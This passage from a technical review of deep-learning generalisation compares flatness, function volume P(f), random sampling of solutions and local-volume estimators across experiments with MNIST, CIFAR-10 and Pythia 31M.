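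They stopped each run at the first epoch with no training errors and measured sharpness as Keskar and colleagues had, by the largest rise in loss within a small box. For function volume, they defined f as the network's labels on the training and test images and estimated log P(f) with a Gaussian process. f excludes the attack set, so every network fits the same training set S. P(S) is therefore the same for all of them, and only P(f) varies.

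### Where sharpness and P(f) agree

On the seven-bit problem of Valle Pérez and colleagues, P(f) can be estimated by sampling weights directly, without a Gaussian process. Zhang, Reid and colleagues did this with 10⁸ random settings of the weights, then measured sharpness for the 1,000 functions that SGD found most often. The more common functions were flatter, and the constant functions, all zeros or all ones, were the flattest and most common.

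This result links sharpness to P(f) but not to generalisation, because the networks were trained on all 128 inputs, leaving no new ones to test them on. It also covers a narrow group of functions, most of which give nearly all inputs the same label.

On the image tasks with SGD, test accuracy and log P(f) fell closely together as the attack set grew. Sharper networks also tended to be less accurate, but with much more scatter. These results fit the view that flatness is a rough local measure of function volume.

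### How Entropy-SGD looks for wide valleys

The next step was to change the optimiser. One alternative was Adam, and another was a method that Chaudhari, Choromanska and colleagues (2016), in *Entropy-SGD*, designed to find wide valleys. Instead of minimising the loss, Entropy-SGD maximises the local entropy,

F(w) = log ∫ exp(−L(w′) − (γ/2)‖w − w′‖²) dw′.

The integral runs over all settings of the weights w′ but gives more weight to those near w, so F is high where a lot of the nearby space has low loss. A larger γ means a smaller neighbourhood. At a quadratic minimum with loss L₀ and curvatures λᵢ, the integral gives

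F = −L₀ − ½ Σ log(λᵢ + γ) + constant.

With one weight and γ = 1, local entropy is 1.96 higher at a minimum with curvature 1 than at an equally deep one with curvature 100. Entropy-SGD therefore favours the flatter minimum unless its loss is more than 1.96 higher. Local entropy sums a term for each curvature, so it is closer to the logarithm of a local volume than to sharpness in the steepest direction.

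The gradient of F is γ(⟨w′⟩ − w), where ⟨w′⟩ is the average position under the weighting in the integral. Entropy-SGD estimates this average with an inner loop that starts from w, takes 5 to 20 noisy gradient steps with a pull back towards w, and keeps a running average of the positions it visits. It then moves w towards that average. If w lies between a wide valley and an equally deep narrow one, the average is nearer the wide one, because more of the low-loss space is there. In most of their image experiments, Chaudhari and colleagues raised γ during training so that the search became more local.

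Entropy-SGD, an optimiser that looks for wide valleys in the loss, hardly changed accuracy on images. Chaudhari and colleagues report that its error was 1.37% for a fully connected network on MNIST, compared with 1.39% for Adam, and 7.81% on CIFAR-10, compared with 7.71% for SGD. It did slightly better than the usual optimisers on two text-prediction tasks.

### Changing the optimiser

Zhang, Reid and colleagues repeated the attack-set experiment with each optimiser separately.

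| Network and data | Optimiser | Does sharpness follow test accuracy? | Does log P(f) follow test accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | SGD, full-batch gradient descent | Loosely | Closely |
| Small network, MNIST | Adam, Entropy-SGD, Adagrad, RMSprop, SGD with momentum | No | Closely |
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | SGD | Loosely | Closely |
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | Adam | No | Closely |
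| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | SGD, Adam | Loosely | Closely |

The choice of sharpness measure does not seem to explain the failure with Adam. On MNIST, the largest curvature and the product of the 50 largest curvatures failed in the same way. Another 100 to 500 epochs of training did not restore the correlation, and the results were similar with 10,000 training images instead of 500.

The correlation between sharpness and generalisation broke down less on ResNet-50. Zhang, Reid and colleagues could not train this network with Adam to fit attack sets of more than 2,500 images, so the comparison covers only half the intended range. A narrower range usually makes a correlation harder to see, so it probably does not explain why the correlation held up better here. The researchers left open whether the breakdown is a general property of these optimisers or depends on the architecture and data.

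Adaptive optimisers can settle where the raw curvature is too high for gradient descent. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (2022) attributes this to their ability to adjust the rescaling during training. Settling at such high curvature may partly explain why Adam, RMSprop and Adagrad broke the correlation. It does not explain why momentum also did, since the stability limit for momentum applies to raw curvature.

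Differences in training loss could also matter. The networks all had zero classification error when Zhang, Reid and colleagues measured them, but their cross-entropy loss may have differed, and a network's confidence affects its sharpness. Training for a fixed number of extra epochs does not equalise the loss. Comparing networks at matched training loss, as Jiang and colleagues did in their survey, would show how much of the breakdown comes from confidence.

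### Further training and rescaling

To see how both measures change over time, Zhang, Reid and colleagues trained the small network on 500 MNIST images without an attack set. It reached zero training error at epoch 140, and they kept training it for another 1,000 epochs. Sharpness and log P(f) fell until epoch 140. After that, log P(f) stayed constant because the network's predicted labels no longer changed, but sharpness kept falling as the network became more confident.

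Rescaling the layers at epoch 639, using the transformation of Dinh and colleagues with α = 5.9, made sharpness jump but at first left the function and log P(f) unchanged. The rescaled network had such steep gradients that the next SGD steps moved it away from zero training error. Its log P(f) briefly rose, probably because a random change to the parameters is more likely to produce a common function than a rare one. Training then returned the network to nearly the same function as before. With α = 5.0, sharpness still jumped, but the network kept fitting the training data and log P(f) did not change.

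This confirms Dinh and colleagues' objection on a trained network. But sharpness soon fell again, and in a run of thousands more epochs its curve eventually looked like a continuation of the pre-rescaling curve. Training evidently moves away from such artificially sharp points, so they may be largely irrelevant to the solutions optimisers normally reach.

### What the attack set leaves untested

Nearly all the variation in test accuracy came from the wrong labels. Zhang, Reid and colleagues report that Adam and Entropy-SGD generalised about as well as plain SGD, and that the networks' values of log P(f) reflected this. They were mainly asking why networks generalise at all, and their design suits that question. In their experiment, log P(f) tracked the loss of test accuracy caused by wrong labels, whichever optimiser did the training. The results do little to explain why one optimiser generalises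 better than another, because the optimisers hardly differed.

The comparison also gives log P(f) an advantage. Sharpness depends on the weights and the training loss, but log P(f) also depends on the network's answers to the test images. Since every network fits S,

log P(f) = log P(S) + log P(test labels | S),

where "test labels" means the labels that the network gives, whether right or wrong. The first term is constant, so log P(f) measures how well the network's test answers agree with the predictions of a Gaussian process that has seen only the correct training data.

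Suppose this Gaussian process gave the right label a probability of 90% on every test image, independently. Each mistake by the trained network would then lower log P(f) by ln 9, or about 2.2. Log P(f) would be about 659 lower for a network with 400 mistakes than for one with 100, and a plot of log P(f) against accuracy would be a straight line. Real test images vary in difficulty and are not fully independent, which adds scatter, but one should still expect a close correlation whenever the Gaussian process itself generalises well.

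The result is still informative, because the Gaussian process generalises well only if the architecture gives more volume to functions that label new images correctly, as the volume hypothesis asserts. But the closer fit of log P(f) is weak evidence that volume explains generalisation better than flatness does, since no measure computed from the training data alone used the same information. Zhang, Reid and colleagues also say that the correlation still needs a theoretical explanation, although they cite a bound that suggests a relationship in the same direction.

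Without further assumptions, log P(f) also could not explain an advantage of one optimiser over another, because P(f) is the same for every optimiser. If SGD ended at more probable functions than Adam, log P(f) would reflect the difference, but the cause would have to be how the two methods move through weight space.

### Later tests

Two later studies repeated the basic comparison using estimates of local volume instead of a Gaussian process. Scherlis and Belrose trained a 3.4-million-weight convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with and without a term that rewarded bad performance on extra images. The network trained with this term generalised worse and ended with a smaller local volume. Fan and colleagues added mislabelled images to subsets of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and also found smaller volumes, except in a few CIFAR-10 runs with little mislabelled data. These results support the link between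 bad labels and small volume, although local volume and P(f) are different quantities.

Fan and colleagues added correctly labelled images instead, a control that the attack-set experiments lacked. Networks trained on all 60,000 MNIST images scored 97.7% on the test set, and those trained on only 60 scored 67.5%. But when Fan and colleagues measured both groups on the loss for just those 60 images, the more accurate networks lay in smaller and sharper regions. Fitting more data seems to make a solution sharper whether the extra labels are right or wrong, although wrong labels shrink the region more. Some of the correlation between sharpness and poor accuracy in attack-set experiments may therefore reflect the number of extra examples the network had to fit. Computing log P(f) for these networks would show whether function volume predicts accuracy better than sharpness does when the extra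 labels are correct.

There is also evidence that a better measure of flatness can predict generalisation across training methods. In *Deep Networks on Toroids*, Pittorino, Ferraro and colleagues (2022) rescaled every hidden unit's incoming weights to length one and adjusted its outgoing weights to keep the function the same. They also measured flatness by the rise in classification error instead of loss, which removes the effect of confidence. Flatter solutions generalised better across the three methods they compared: SGD with momentum, replicated SGD (which trains several linked copies of a network to find flat regions), and SGD from starting weights chosen to make it generalise badly.

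This weakens the case against flatness, because rescaling and confidence are two of the main reasons that ordinary sharpness measures fail. But the comparison does not include Adam, and the deliberately bad starting weights play much the same role as an attack set. The difference between SGD and replicated SGD is more relevant to the choice of optimiser, but replicated SGD changes other aspects of training besides the flatness of the solution.

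Entropy-SGD may also do better than Zhang, Reid and colleagues' 2021 experiment suggests, because they used default settings. Pittorino, Lucibello and colleagues developed a training schedule for both Entropy-SGD and replicated SGD in *Entropic gradient descent algorithms and wide flat minima* (2020). With this schedule, they consistently found minima that were flatter by two measures and lowered the test error of common architectures. A stronger version of the 2021 experiment would use this schedule, leave out the attack set, and check whether flatness or log P(f) accounts for the improvement over SGD.

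## Random solutions against trained ones

If volume explains why networks generalise, a random network that fits the training data should do about as well on new data as a trained one. The attack-set experiments could not test this because an optimiser produced every network in them. Chiang and colleagues tested it in 2022 with guess and check, which draws random weights until a network fits the training data. They reported that these networks reached test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained with SGD.

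### Guess and check

They used LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights, to separate two classes of images from MNIST or CIFAR-10. They drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1 and kept only the networks that classified every training image correctly. They could use at most 32 training images, because the number of random draws needed grows exponentially with the size of the training set. Coin tosses would label 16 images correctly about once in 65,000 tries, and 32 images about once in 4.3 billion.

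Chiang, Ni and colleagues point out in *Loss landscape is all you need*, a talk on the same work, that LeNet can fit such a small set of training images perfectly and still misclassify 10,000 test images. The random networks that fitted the data nevertheless did much better than linear models.

Chiang and colleagues' comparison with SGD depended on how they grouped the networks. Once a ReLU network classifies every training image correctly, scaling up its weights drives the loss towards zero without changing any predicted label. They therefore normalised each layer's weights before computing the loss, and compared random and trained networks only when their normalised losses fell in the same narrow range. In the talk, they acknowledge that SGD would do much better without this grouping, because most random solutions have higher losses. Grouping by loss shows whether networks with equal losses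 generalise equally well, but it hides any advantage SGD gains by reaching lower losses. Among random networks with perfect training accuracy, those with lower losses did generalise better.

For larger training sets, Chiang and colleagues switched to optimisers that use no gradients. Pattern Search changes one weight at a time, and random greedy search tries random changes near the best solution so far. With ten classes and 100 to 1,000 training images, both methods generalised about as well as SGD. Chiang and colleagues note that this result does not directly support the volume hypothesis. Both methods improve a network step by step, so they don't sample solutions in proportion to volume.

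### The starting weights

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the similar performance of random and trained networks to a poor choice of starting weights for SGD. They produced 2,000 LeNets by random sampling and 2,000 by SGD, all fitting the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When SGD started from weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the original experiment, the trained networks averaged 83.6% on the test set and the random ones 82.8%. With Kaiming initialisation, a standard method that draws smaller weights for layers with more inputs, SGD reached 96.3%. The random networks did about as well as before, because rescaling a whole layer doesn't change the labels a network predicts.

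Large starting weights stop SGD too early. Let z be the network's output for the correct class minus its output for the wrong one. The loss on an image is log(1 + e^(−z)), and its slope with respect to z has size

1/(1 + e^z),

which is 0.27 at z = 1 but only 2 × 10⁻⁹ at z = 20. In a five-layer network, making every weight five times larger multiplies z by 5⁵ = 3,125. A network with large weights therefore has almost no gradient left as soon as it gets the training images right, and it stays close to the first solution it finds.

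Chance is 50% on this task, so the random networks achieve about 70% of the trained networks' advantage over chance. This substantially supports the idea that architecture explains why networks generalise at all. But good training raises accuracy by 13.5 percentage points and removes nearly four-fifths of the random networks' errors, so the difference is hard to call a second-order correction.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from random networks that already fitted the data. Further training improved almost all of them, and they ended with about the same accuracies and normalised losses as networks trained in the usual way. SGD therefore moves away from typical solutions even when it starts at one. Peleg and Hein conclude that the functions SGD finds occupy only a small part of the volume that fits the training set.

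Part of the difference probably arises because guess and check accepts any network that gets the labels right, however narrowly, while SGD keeps lowering the loss. A defender of the volume hypothesis could therefore argue that a random sampler that also required low loss might do better. But one of Peleg and Hein's results suggests that loss does not explain the whole difference. After a single epoch from good starting weights, SGD's normalised losses covered roughly the same range as those of guess and check and were about as widely spread. Among networks with similar losses, the trained ones were still more accurate.

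### Width and depth

Comparing the two methods can also show why larger networks generalise differently. Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of a change in architecture to the architecture itself if it appears in both random and trained networks, and to SGD if it appears only in trained ones. They varied the width and depth of a fully connected network, a small residual network and LeNet. The tasks were to distinguish 0s from 7s in MNIST, with up to 32 training images, and birds from ships in CIFAR-10, with up to 24. For each setting they collected 100 networks that fitted the data, and repeated this with four different training sets.

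Wider networks generalised better in every case when trained with SGD. Width hardly affected how well random networks generalised, apart from a slight improvement among the narrower LeNets on CIFAR-10. The probability of fitting the training set, P(S), also stayed about the same. This makes sense if the networks are already wide enough to behave like Gaussian processes, because extra width then barely changes which functions are common. So the benefit of width in these experiments comes from SGD.

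The narrowest LeNet could also represent better solutions than SGD found when training on only a few images. When Peleg and Hein trained it on 400 images, it still fitted all of them and generalised well. The same weights would have fitted any small subset of those images, but SGD did not find such weights when training on only the subset.

Chiang and colleagues had reported that wider random networks did better. The disagreement comes from how they normalised the loss before grouping the networks. They divided z by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms, where the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of a layer's squared weights. Peleg and Hein instead divided it by the steepest slope of z with respect to the input image x:

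z(x) / max ‖∇ₓz‖.

If z changes by at most L for each unit of distance between images, an image with output difference z must be at least z/L away from the boundary between the two classes. The new ratio only estimates this distance, called the margin, because Peleg and Hein computed the slope at the training and test images and may have missed steeper places.

The Frobenius norm is a worse substitute for the slope in wider layers. A layer that passes k signals through unchanged has a slope of 1 but a Frobenius norm of √k. With 100 signals, the old method divides z by 10, a factor unrelated to the margin. Networks of different widths can therefore have the same normalised loss but very different margins. When Peleg and Hein grouped networks by the new measure, wider random networks did worse within each group. Because the trend reverses with the choice of normalisation, average test accuracy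 over all random solutions is a safer guide. Width had little effect on that average.

When Peleg and Hein added layers, random networks became less accurate, and trained networks either became less accurate or stayed the same. Deeper random networks were also less likely to fit the training data. SGD could compensate for the added depth on the easy task of telling 0 from 7, but not on harder ones such as telling 3 from 5. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the loss of accuracy to the architecture, though only for training sets this small. Deep networks are known to generalise well with enough data, and Peleg and Hein expect random deep networks to do so too, but guess and check is far too slow to test this.

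Even on small datasets, the effect of depth varies with the task. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, studied a small network that separates points on two spirals. Most of the parameter-space volume that fitted the training data had very high test accuracy, and this accuracy rose with depth.

### How the Wang–Landau algorithm measures volume

Guess and check does not work for training sets of a few hundred images, because random networks that fit them are far too rare. Statistical physicists had a similar problem counting the states of a material at each energy. In 2001, Wang and Landau introduced an algorithm that solves it with a random walk. Pakman and colleagues used this algorithm to estimate g(A, Q), the number of weight settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. Each pair of accuracies is a cell, and the algorithm works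 as follows.

1. Set the estimate g(A, Q) to 1 in every cell, set a factor f to e ≈ 2.718, and choose a starting network.
2. Change a few weights at random, and compute the new network's accuracies, A′ and Q′.
3. Move to the new network with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)), and otherwise stay at the old one.
4. Multiply g by f in the cell that the walk now occupies, and add one to that cell's count of visits.
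5. Repeat until the visits are spread almost evenly, for example until the least visited cell has at least 80% of the average count. Then reset the counts, replace f with √f and continue.
6. Stop when f is very close to 1.

Suppose one cell contains a million networks and another contains one. An ordinary random walk would spend almost all its time in the larger cell. If the estimate g is correct for both cells, the Wang–Landau walk accepts every proposed move into the small cell but only one in a million proposed moves out of it, so it spends equal time in both. If the estimate for a cell is too low, the walk visits that cell too often, and each visit raises the estimate.

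Reducing f makes these corrections smaller. Pakman and colleagues stopped after log f had fallen from 1 to 2⁻¹⁷, when one visit changed an estimate by less than 0.001%. The results give only the relative sizes of the cells, which are enough to find the most common test accuracy among networks that fit the training data.

### Typical solutions in small networks

Yang, Zhang and colleagues applied the method to networks with continuous weights in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (2025; published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in 2026). They treated the weights as the positions of atoms and the training loss as their energy. For the smallest networks they changed one weight at a time, and for larger ones they used molecular dynamics, which moves all the weights together according to simulated forces. Molecular dynamics requires differentiable quantities, so they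 replaced test accuracy with a smooth approximation that was within 1.5 percentage points of the true value after the early part of each run. They also limited every weight to between −2/√W and 2/√W, where W is the network's width, because the volume would otherwise be infinite.

The logarithm of the volume with training loss L and test accuracy a is the entropy, S(L, a). A network drawn at random from all those with training loss L has an average test accuracy of

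∫ a e^S(L,a) da / ∫ e^S(L,a) da.

Yang and colleagues compared this typical accuracy with the average accuracy of SGD runs at the same training loss. For regression tasks, they similarly compared test losses.

| Task | Training examples | Weights | Typical networks compared with trained ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points on two spirals, two classes | 40 | 116 in the smallest network | Clearly better in all eight experiments |
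| House prices | 730 | 6,661 | Lower test loss |
| MNIST | 250 | 362 | About 76% accuracy against 68% |
| CIFAR-10, deer against frogs | 2,500 | 43,604 | Better |
| Electronic band gaps of polymers | About 450 | 38,501 | Slightly better or equal |
| Numerical values on a spiral pattern | 250 | 1,051 to 1,005,001 | Better in narrow networks, equal at width 1,000 |

The polymer task used a pretrained chemical language model, but Yang and colleagues kept it fixed and sampled only the small network that turned its output into a prediction. They chose SGD for most comparisons because it often generalises better than Adam, and they tuned its learning rate and batch size. They used Adam on the last task because SGD did much worse there.

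A separate simulation supports the MNIST result. Yang and colleagues let the weights move at a low temperature, without the Wang–Landau corrections, and test accuracy rose slowly towards the predicted 76%. Accuracy rose over time even among moments with a training loss between 0.04 and 0.041, so the overall fall in training loss can't explain all of the improvement. The simulation was drifting towards networks that fitted the training data equally well but had higher test accuracy, as one would expect if those networks filled more of the parameter space.

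These results support the volume hypothesis more strongly than the original guess-and-check experiments did, since typical networks often beat trained ones. They also show that SGD can make generalisation worse. However, the typical networks' advantage shrank as the networks became wider. On the spiral task with numerical values, it disappeared at a width of 1,000, where the network had about a million weights. On house prices it had almost disappeared at a width of 100, and on the polymer task typical and trained networks did equally well at widths of 50 and 100.

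The trend with width agrees with Peleg and Hein's finding that SGD benefits from width much more than random sampling does. It also suggests that the advantage on MNIST was large partly because the network is hard to train well. SGD reached only 68% with 362 weights and 250 images, whereas the larger networks that Pakman and colleagues trained on 300 images averaged 77% to 84%.

Later work by some of the same researchers looked at grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it begins to generalise. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* reports a larger advantage for typical solutions on these tasks and attributes the delay to optimisers that lower the loss too fast and get trapped in poor minima. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) found that, on modular arithmetic, networks from high-volume regions kept about 95% accuracy on the original task after memorising noisy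 data, while networks trained with AdamW fell to about 75%. Ordinary training is known to fail to generalise for a long time on grokking tasks, so they are a poor guide to how it compares with random sampling on other tasks.

### Binary networks with up to 600 images

Pakman and colleagues tried to explain why Peleg and Hein's random networks did worse than trained ones while Yang and colleagues' did better. They noticed that the experiments used different amounts of data and suspected that volume matters more as the training set grows. To test this, they estimated the density of solutions for training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with ten classes in each.

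They restricted every weight to 1 or −1, which makes the number of possible networks finite. Their base model had one convolutional layer, two fully connected layers and 75,958 weights. They also tested a version with an extra convolutional layer and a wider one with 151,862 weights. To save time, they split the range of accuracies into overlapping parts, ran a separate walk in each, and occasionally swapped networks between neighbouring walks. Even so, each run with 300 or 600 images took between 274 and 645 hours. They considered only a 10-point range of test accuracy around the peak, which they located by trial and error, so they could have missed a second peak far from the first.

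They trained the networks with BinaryConnect, which stores continuous weights and rounds them to binary ones whenever it computes the network's output. They combined it with Adam for both "gradient descent" (full batches) and "SGD" (mini-batches of 5, 30 or 60 images), as they call them. Because all the trained networks used Adam, comparing them with random networks does not isolate the bias of plain SGD.

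The base model gave the following test accuracies. The last two columns divide the random networks' error rate by the trained networks' error rate.

| Data | Training images | Random | Full-batch Adam | Mini-batch Adam | Error ratio, full batch | Error ratio, mini-batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% | 1.73 | 1.62 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% | 1.99 | 1.54 |
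| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% | 2.17 | 1.37 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% | 1.66 | 1.56 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% | 1.61 | 1.24 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% | 1.39 | 1.35 |

Random networks again generalise far better than chance (10%), but trained ones do better in every row. Full batches did better than mini-batches in 16 of the 18 comparisons across all models. So the noise in small-batch gradients, the usual reason given for why SGD finds flat minima, can't explain the advantage of training here.

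The width results differ somewhat from Peleg and Hein's. The wider model's typical accuracy was 0.8 to 2.4 points above the base model's in five of six cases, and almost the same in the sixth. The extra layer sometimes helped random networks and sometimes hurt them. Pakman and colleagues attribute these differences to the particular networks and datasets.

### Does more data close the gap?

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally diminishes as the training set grows. Measured in percentage points, the gap between random and trained networks does shrink from 30 images to 600 in all 12 comparisons (three models, two datasets and two batch settings). For the MNIST base model with full batches, it falls from 30.2 points to 13.5. In four of the 12 comparisons, however, the gap widens again between 300 and 600 images.

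A gap in percentage points tends to shrink whenever both methods become more accurate. If more data halved both error rates, the gap would also halve, but the ratio of the random networks' error rate to the trained networks' would stay the same. Between 30 and 600 images, this ratio falls for all three models on Fashion-MNIST, with both full batches and mini-batches. On MNIST, it rises for all three models with full batches, but with mini-batches it falls for the base model and rises for the other two. By this measure, whether the optimiser matters less with more data depends on the dataset and on how one trains.

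Another measure of gradient training's advantage is how much more data random networks need to match trained ones. In all 12 comparisons, random networks that fitted 600 images did worse than trained networks that had seen 300, so at this scale random networks need more than twice as much data. Random networks that fitted 300 images always beat trained networks that had seen 30, so at the low end they need less than ten times as much. Three training-set sizes are too few to show whether this multiple grows or shrinks as the training set gets larger.

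Pakman and colleagues also found that the density of solutions becomes more sharply peaked as the training set grows, so solutions a given number of points better than typical ones become rarer. Near the peak, the logarithm of the density falls roughly in proportion to the square of the distance from the peak, at a rate set by the curvature. If the gap between typical and trained networks halves while the curvature quadruples, networks as good as the trained ones are just as rare as before. A shrinking gap therefore does not show that random sampling is becoming more likely to find such networks.

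The amount of data also cannot explain by itself why the earlier experiments disagree. Pakman and colleagues place the work of Yang and colleagues in the "high sample regime", but its MNIST experiment used 250 images, fewer than Pakman and colleagues used in two of their three training sets. Typical networks were 8 points better than trained ones with 250 images, but between 6.5 and 16.6 points worse with 300.

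Network size is a more likely reason for the difference. The MNIST networks had 362 weights in one study and at least 75,958 in the other, and Yang and colleagues found that the advantage of typical solutions fades in wider networks. The training criterion may matter too. Guess and check and the binary-network experiments count every network without training errors, including those that barely get the labels right. Yang and colleagues compared networks with equally low training loss and limited the size of the weights, so a network could not reach low loss just by scaling up its outputs. Chiang and colleagues found that random networks with lower loss generalised better, so this stricter requirement probably favours typical solutions. Measuring the density of solutions at matched training loss, while varying width and the amount of data separately, would show how much each factor contributes.

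Even 600 images are only 1% of the MNIST training set. With 10,000 images, SGD and the infinitely wide Gaussian process of Mingard and colleagues had similar average errors. That fits the idea that the optimiser matters less with more data, but Peleg and Hein object that the infinite-width approximation does not apply to practical networks. For finite networks, Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove that random solutions generalise with enough data if a much smaller network can explain the labels. Their theorem doesn't establish whether training would do better, and *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* calls it an open question whether the volume hypothesis holds for wide and deep networks.

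## Measuring the volume around a trained network

Random sampling and the Wang–Landau algorithm measure volume across the whole of weight space, but only for small networks or small training sets. Estimating the local volume around one trained network takes much less computation, because training has already found the region to measure. Researchers have estimated this volume for a language model with 30 million weights, but the estimate leaves out all the other regions with the same loss or behaviour.

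### Stepping outwards from a solution

Huang and colleagues took the region around a solution to be all the weights they could reach in a straight line without the training loss rising above 0.1. They picked a random direction u, moved along it until the loss crossed this cutoff, and recorded the distance r(u). In n dimensions, the volume of the region is

V = ωₙ × average of r(u)ⁿ,

where ωₙ is the volume of a ball of radius one. In two dimensions this is π times the average squared radius, the usual formula for an area in polar coordinates.

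They estimated the average from 3,000 directions for networks trained with different amounts of the term that rewards wrong answers. The volume fell as test accuracy fell. On the house-number photographs, the regions around good solutions were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than those around bad ones. A small difference in radius can produce a ratio this large when a network has many weights. Their CIFAR-10 version of the same architecture had about 270,000, and in a network of that size a radius 9% greater in every direction is enough.

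### Why the estimate is usually too small

Raising the radius to the power n makes the average depend almost entirely on the longest radius in the sample. In a network with a million weights, a direction with a 1% longer radius than another contributes about 10⁴³²¹ times as much. The directions that contribute most of the volume are so rare that a sample of a few thousand will almost certainly miss them.

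Scherlis and Belrose worked out the size of the error for an ellipsoid with half-widths R₁, …, Rₙ. The distance to its surface in direction u satisfies

1/r² = Σ uᵢ²/Rᵢ².

In high dimensions each uᵢ² averages 1/n, so for nearly every direction 1/r² is close to the average of 1/Rᵢ². If 500 half-widths are 1 and another 500 are 10, nearly every random direction gives a radius of about 1.41. But the true volume depends on the product of the half-widths, and equals that of a ball of radius √10, or about 3.16. A typical estimate is therefore too small by about 350 orders of magnitude.

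The estimator is still unbiased, because very rare directions with enormous values of rⁿ would make up the shortfall. The chance of overestimating the volume by m orders of magnitude is therefore at most one in 10^m. In practice the result is a lower bound, and the larger of two estimates for the same network is almost certainly more accurate.

Comparing two networks is riskier, because one bound may be looser than the other. At a quadratic minimum, 1/Rᵢ² is proportional to the curvature λᵢ, so a typical estimate depends on the sum of the curvatures, whereas the true volume depends on their product. If two regions have the same volume, the one with more uneven curvatures will usually look smaller. Without correction, the method behaves more like a measure of average sharpness than of volume.

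### Finding the flat directions

Scherlis and Belrose reduced the error by sampling flat directions more often. They multiplied each random direction u by a matrix P with determinant 1, measured the radius r along v = Pu, and averaged rⁿ/|v|ⁿ instead of rⁿ. Dividing by |v|ⁿ corrects for the uneven sampling, so the estimator stays unbiased whatever P is. If the region is an ellipsoid and P stretches directions in proportion to its widths, every sample gives the exact volume.

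For a quadratic loss, the ideal P is proportional to H^(−1/2), where H is the Hessian. But on a network with 4,810 weights, the full Hessian hardly improved on plain sampling, while its diagonal entries alone helped a lot. Scherlis and Belrose found this surprising and could not fully explain it. For larger networks, they used the running average of squared gradients that Adam keeps for each weight. This raised the estimates by several times the spread of the plain samples, so more plain sampling would probably never have reached the same values. They do not know how far the improved estimates are from the true values.

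Scherlis and Belrose also changed what the estimator measures, because raw volume can be infinite. In a small dataset of handwritten digits, for example, some pixels were blank in every held-out image, so the weights attached to them could take any value without affecting the outputs. They therefore measured the probability that weights drawn from the network's initialisation distribution fall in the region. They also defined the region by the network's outputs instead of its loss. A changed network counts as inside if its predicted probabilities differ from the original's by an average KL divergence of less than 0.01 nats, which can be measured on unlabelled inputs.

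This makes local volume more similar to the function volume P(f), since both concern the probability of getting a particular behaviour. But it also makes local volume a less direct test of the usual volume hypothesis, which is about regions of low training loss. Two networks can fit the training data equally well and still differ by more than 0.01 nats on other inputs.

### Volume during training

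Scherlis and Belrose trained one CIFAR-10 network normally and another to do badly on extra images. The second network ended with a smaller local volume, but for much of training its volume was larger than the normal network's. It dropped below only at around 30,000 steps, when the second network's validation loss also began to diverge. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the extra loss term at first slowed learning and later made the network overfit. The volumes also differed when they measured behaviour only on clean training images, which both networks handled equally well.

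Volume generally falls during training. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, it dropped quickly at first and then declined smoothly. A partly trained network can therefore have a larger volume than the finished one but perform worse, so volume can indicate generalisation only among networks with similar training loss.

EleutherAI, the research group where Scherlis and Belrose developed the estimator, later applied it to networks learning modular addition. Training again lowered the volume, but the final volumes correlated poorly with how the networks learned. ReLU networks and networks with GELU, a smoother alternative, had similar volumes, yet more of the GELU networks eventually generalised. Larger weights and extra layers did not reduce the volume before training, although the group had expected them to produce more complex functions. The estimator was also worse than other methods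 at detecting deliberately misaligned models and unusual inputs. EleutherAI said it had no plans to continue this research.

### Thirty-nine bits per weight

Scherlis and Belrose estimate that the chance of drawing a network that behaves like the trained Pythia 31M is one in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸). Volume of this kind can serve as a description length. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, describe a code in which the sender and receiver agree on a grid of reference models and give each one a codeword of length

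log(total volume / volume of the model's region).

A larger region needs fewer bits to specify, as in Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's code. If we measure the region by its probability under the initialisation distribution instead of its raw volume, the code length is −log₂ of that probability. This equals the KL divergence in Hinton and van Camp's scheme when the prior is the initialisation distribution and Q is that prior restricted to the region.

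For Pythia 31M, the length is 3.6 × 10⁸ × log₂ 10, or about 1.2 billion bits. The model has 30,494,720 weights, according to EleutherAI's *Pythia-31M* documentation, so this is about 39 bits per weight. Storing every weight as a 32-bit number describes the same model exactly and takes over 200 million fewer bits.

So the figure cannot be close to the length of the shortest description. One reason is that the estimator gives a lower bound on volume and hence an upper bound on length. Another may be that the initialisation distribution is a poor code for trained weights. Under a Gaussian prior, a weight seven standard deviations from the mean takes 35 more bits to encode than one at the mean, however imprecisely the sender specifies it. The choice of cutoff matters much less. Scherlis and Belrose found that volume scaled roughly as the cutoff to the power n/2, so a cutoff ten times looser shortens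 the description by only 1.7 bits per weight. Reducing it to 32 bits per weight this way would require a cutoff of around 200 nats, at which the model would no longer predict text at all.

As a rough yardstick, *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-style models can memorise about 3.6 bits per weight. This figure measures information about the training data. Specifying a model's behaviour could take more bits, but probably not eleven times more.

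The CIFAR-10 network shows why the looseness matters. Its estimated probability is around one in 10 to the power of several million, which corresponds to more than three million bits, while listing the 50,000 training labels takes about 166,000. Under the original description-length argument, a network has learned a real regularity if sending it takes far fewer bits than sending the labels, and this estimate doesn't meet that test. Pythia's 1.2 billion bits is small compared with its training text of about 300 billion tokens, but the 32-bit file is smaller still and would support the same conclusion. Local volume may still be useful for ranking networks that share an architecture and a prior, but it doesn't yet provide a usable description length.

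### More data, smaller regions

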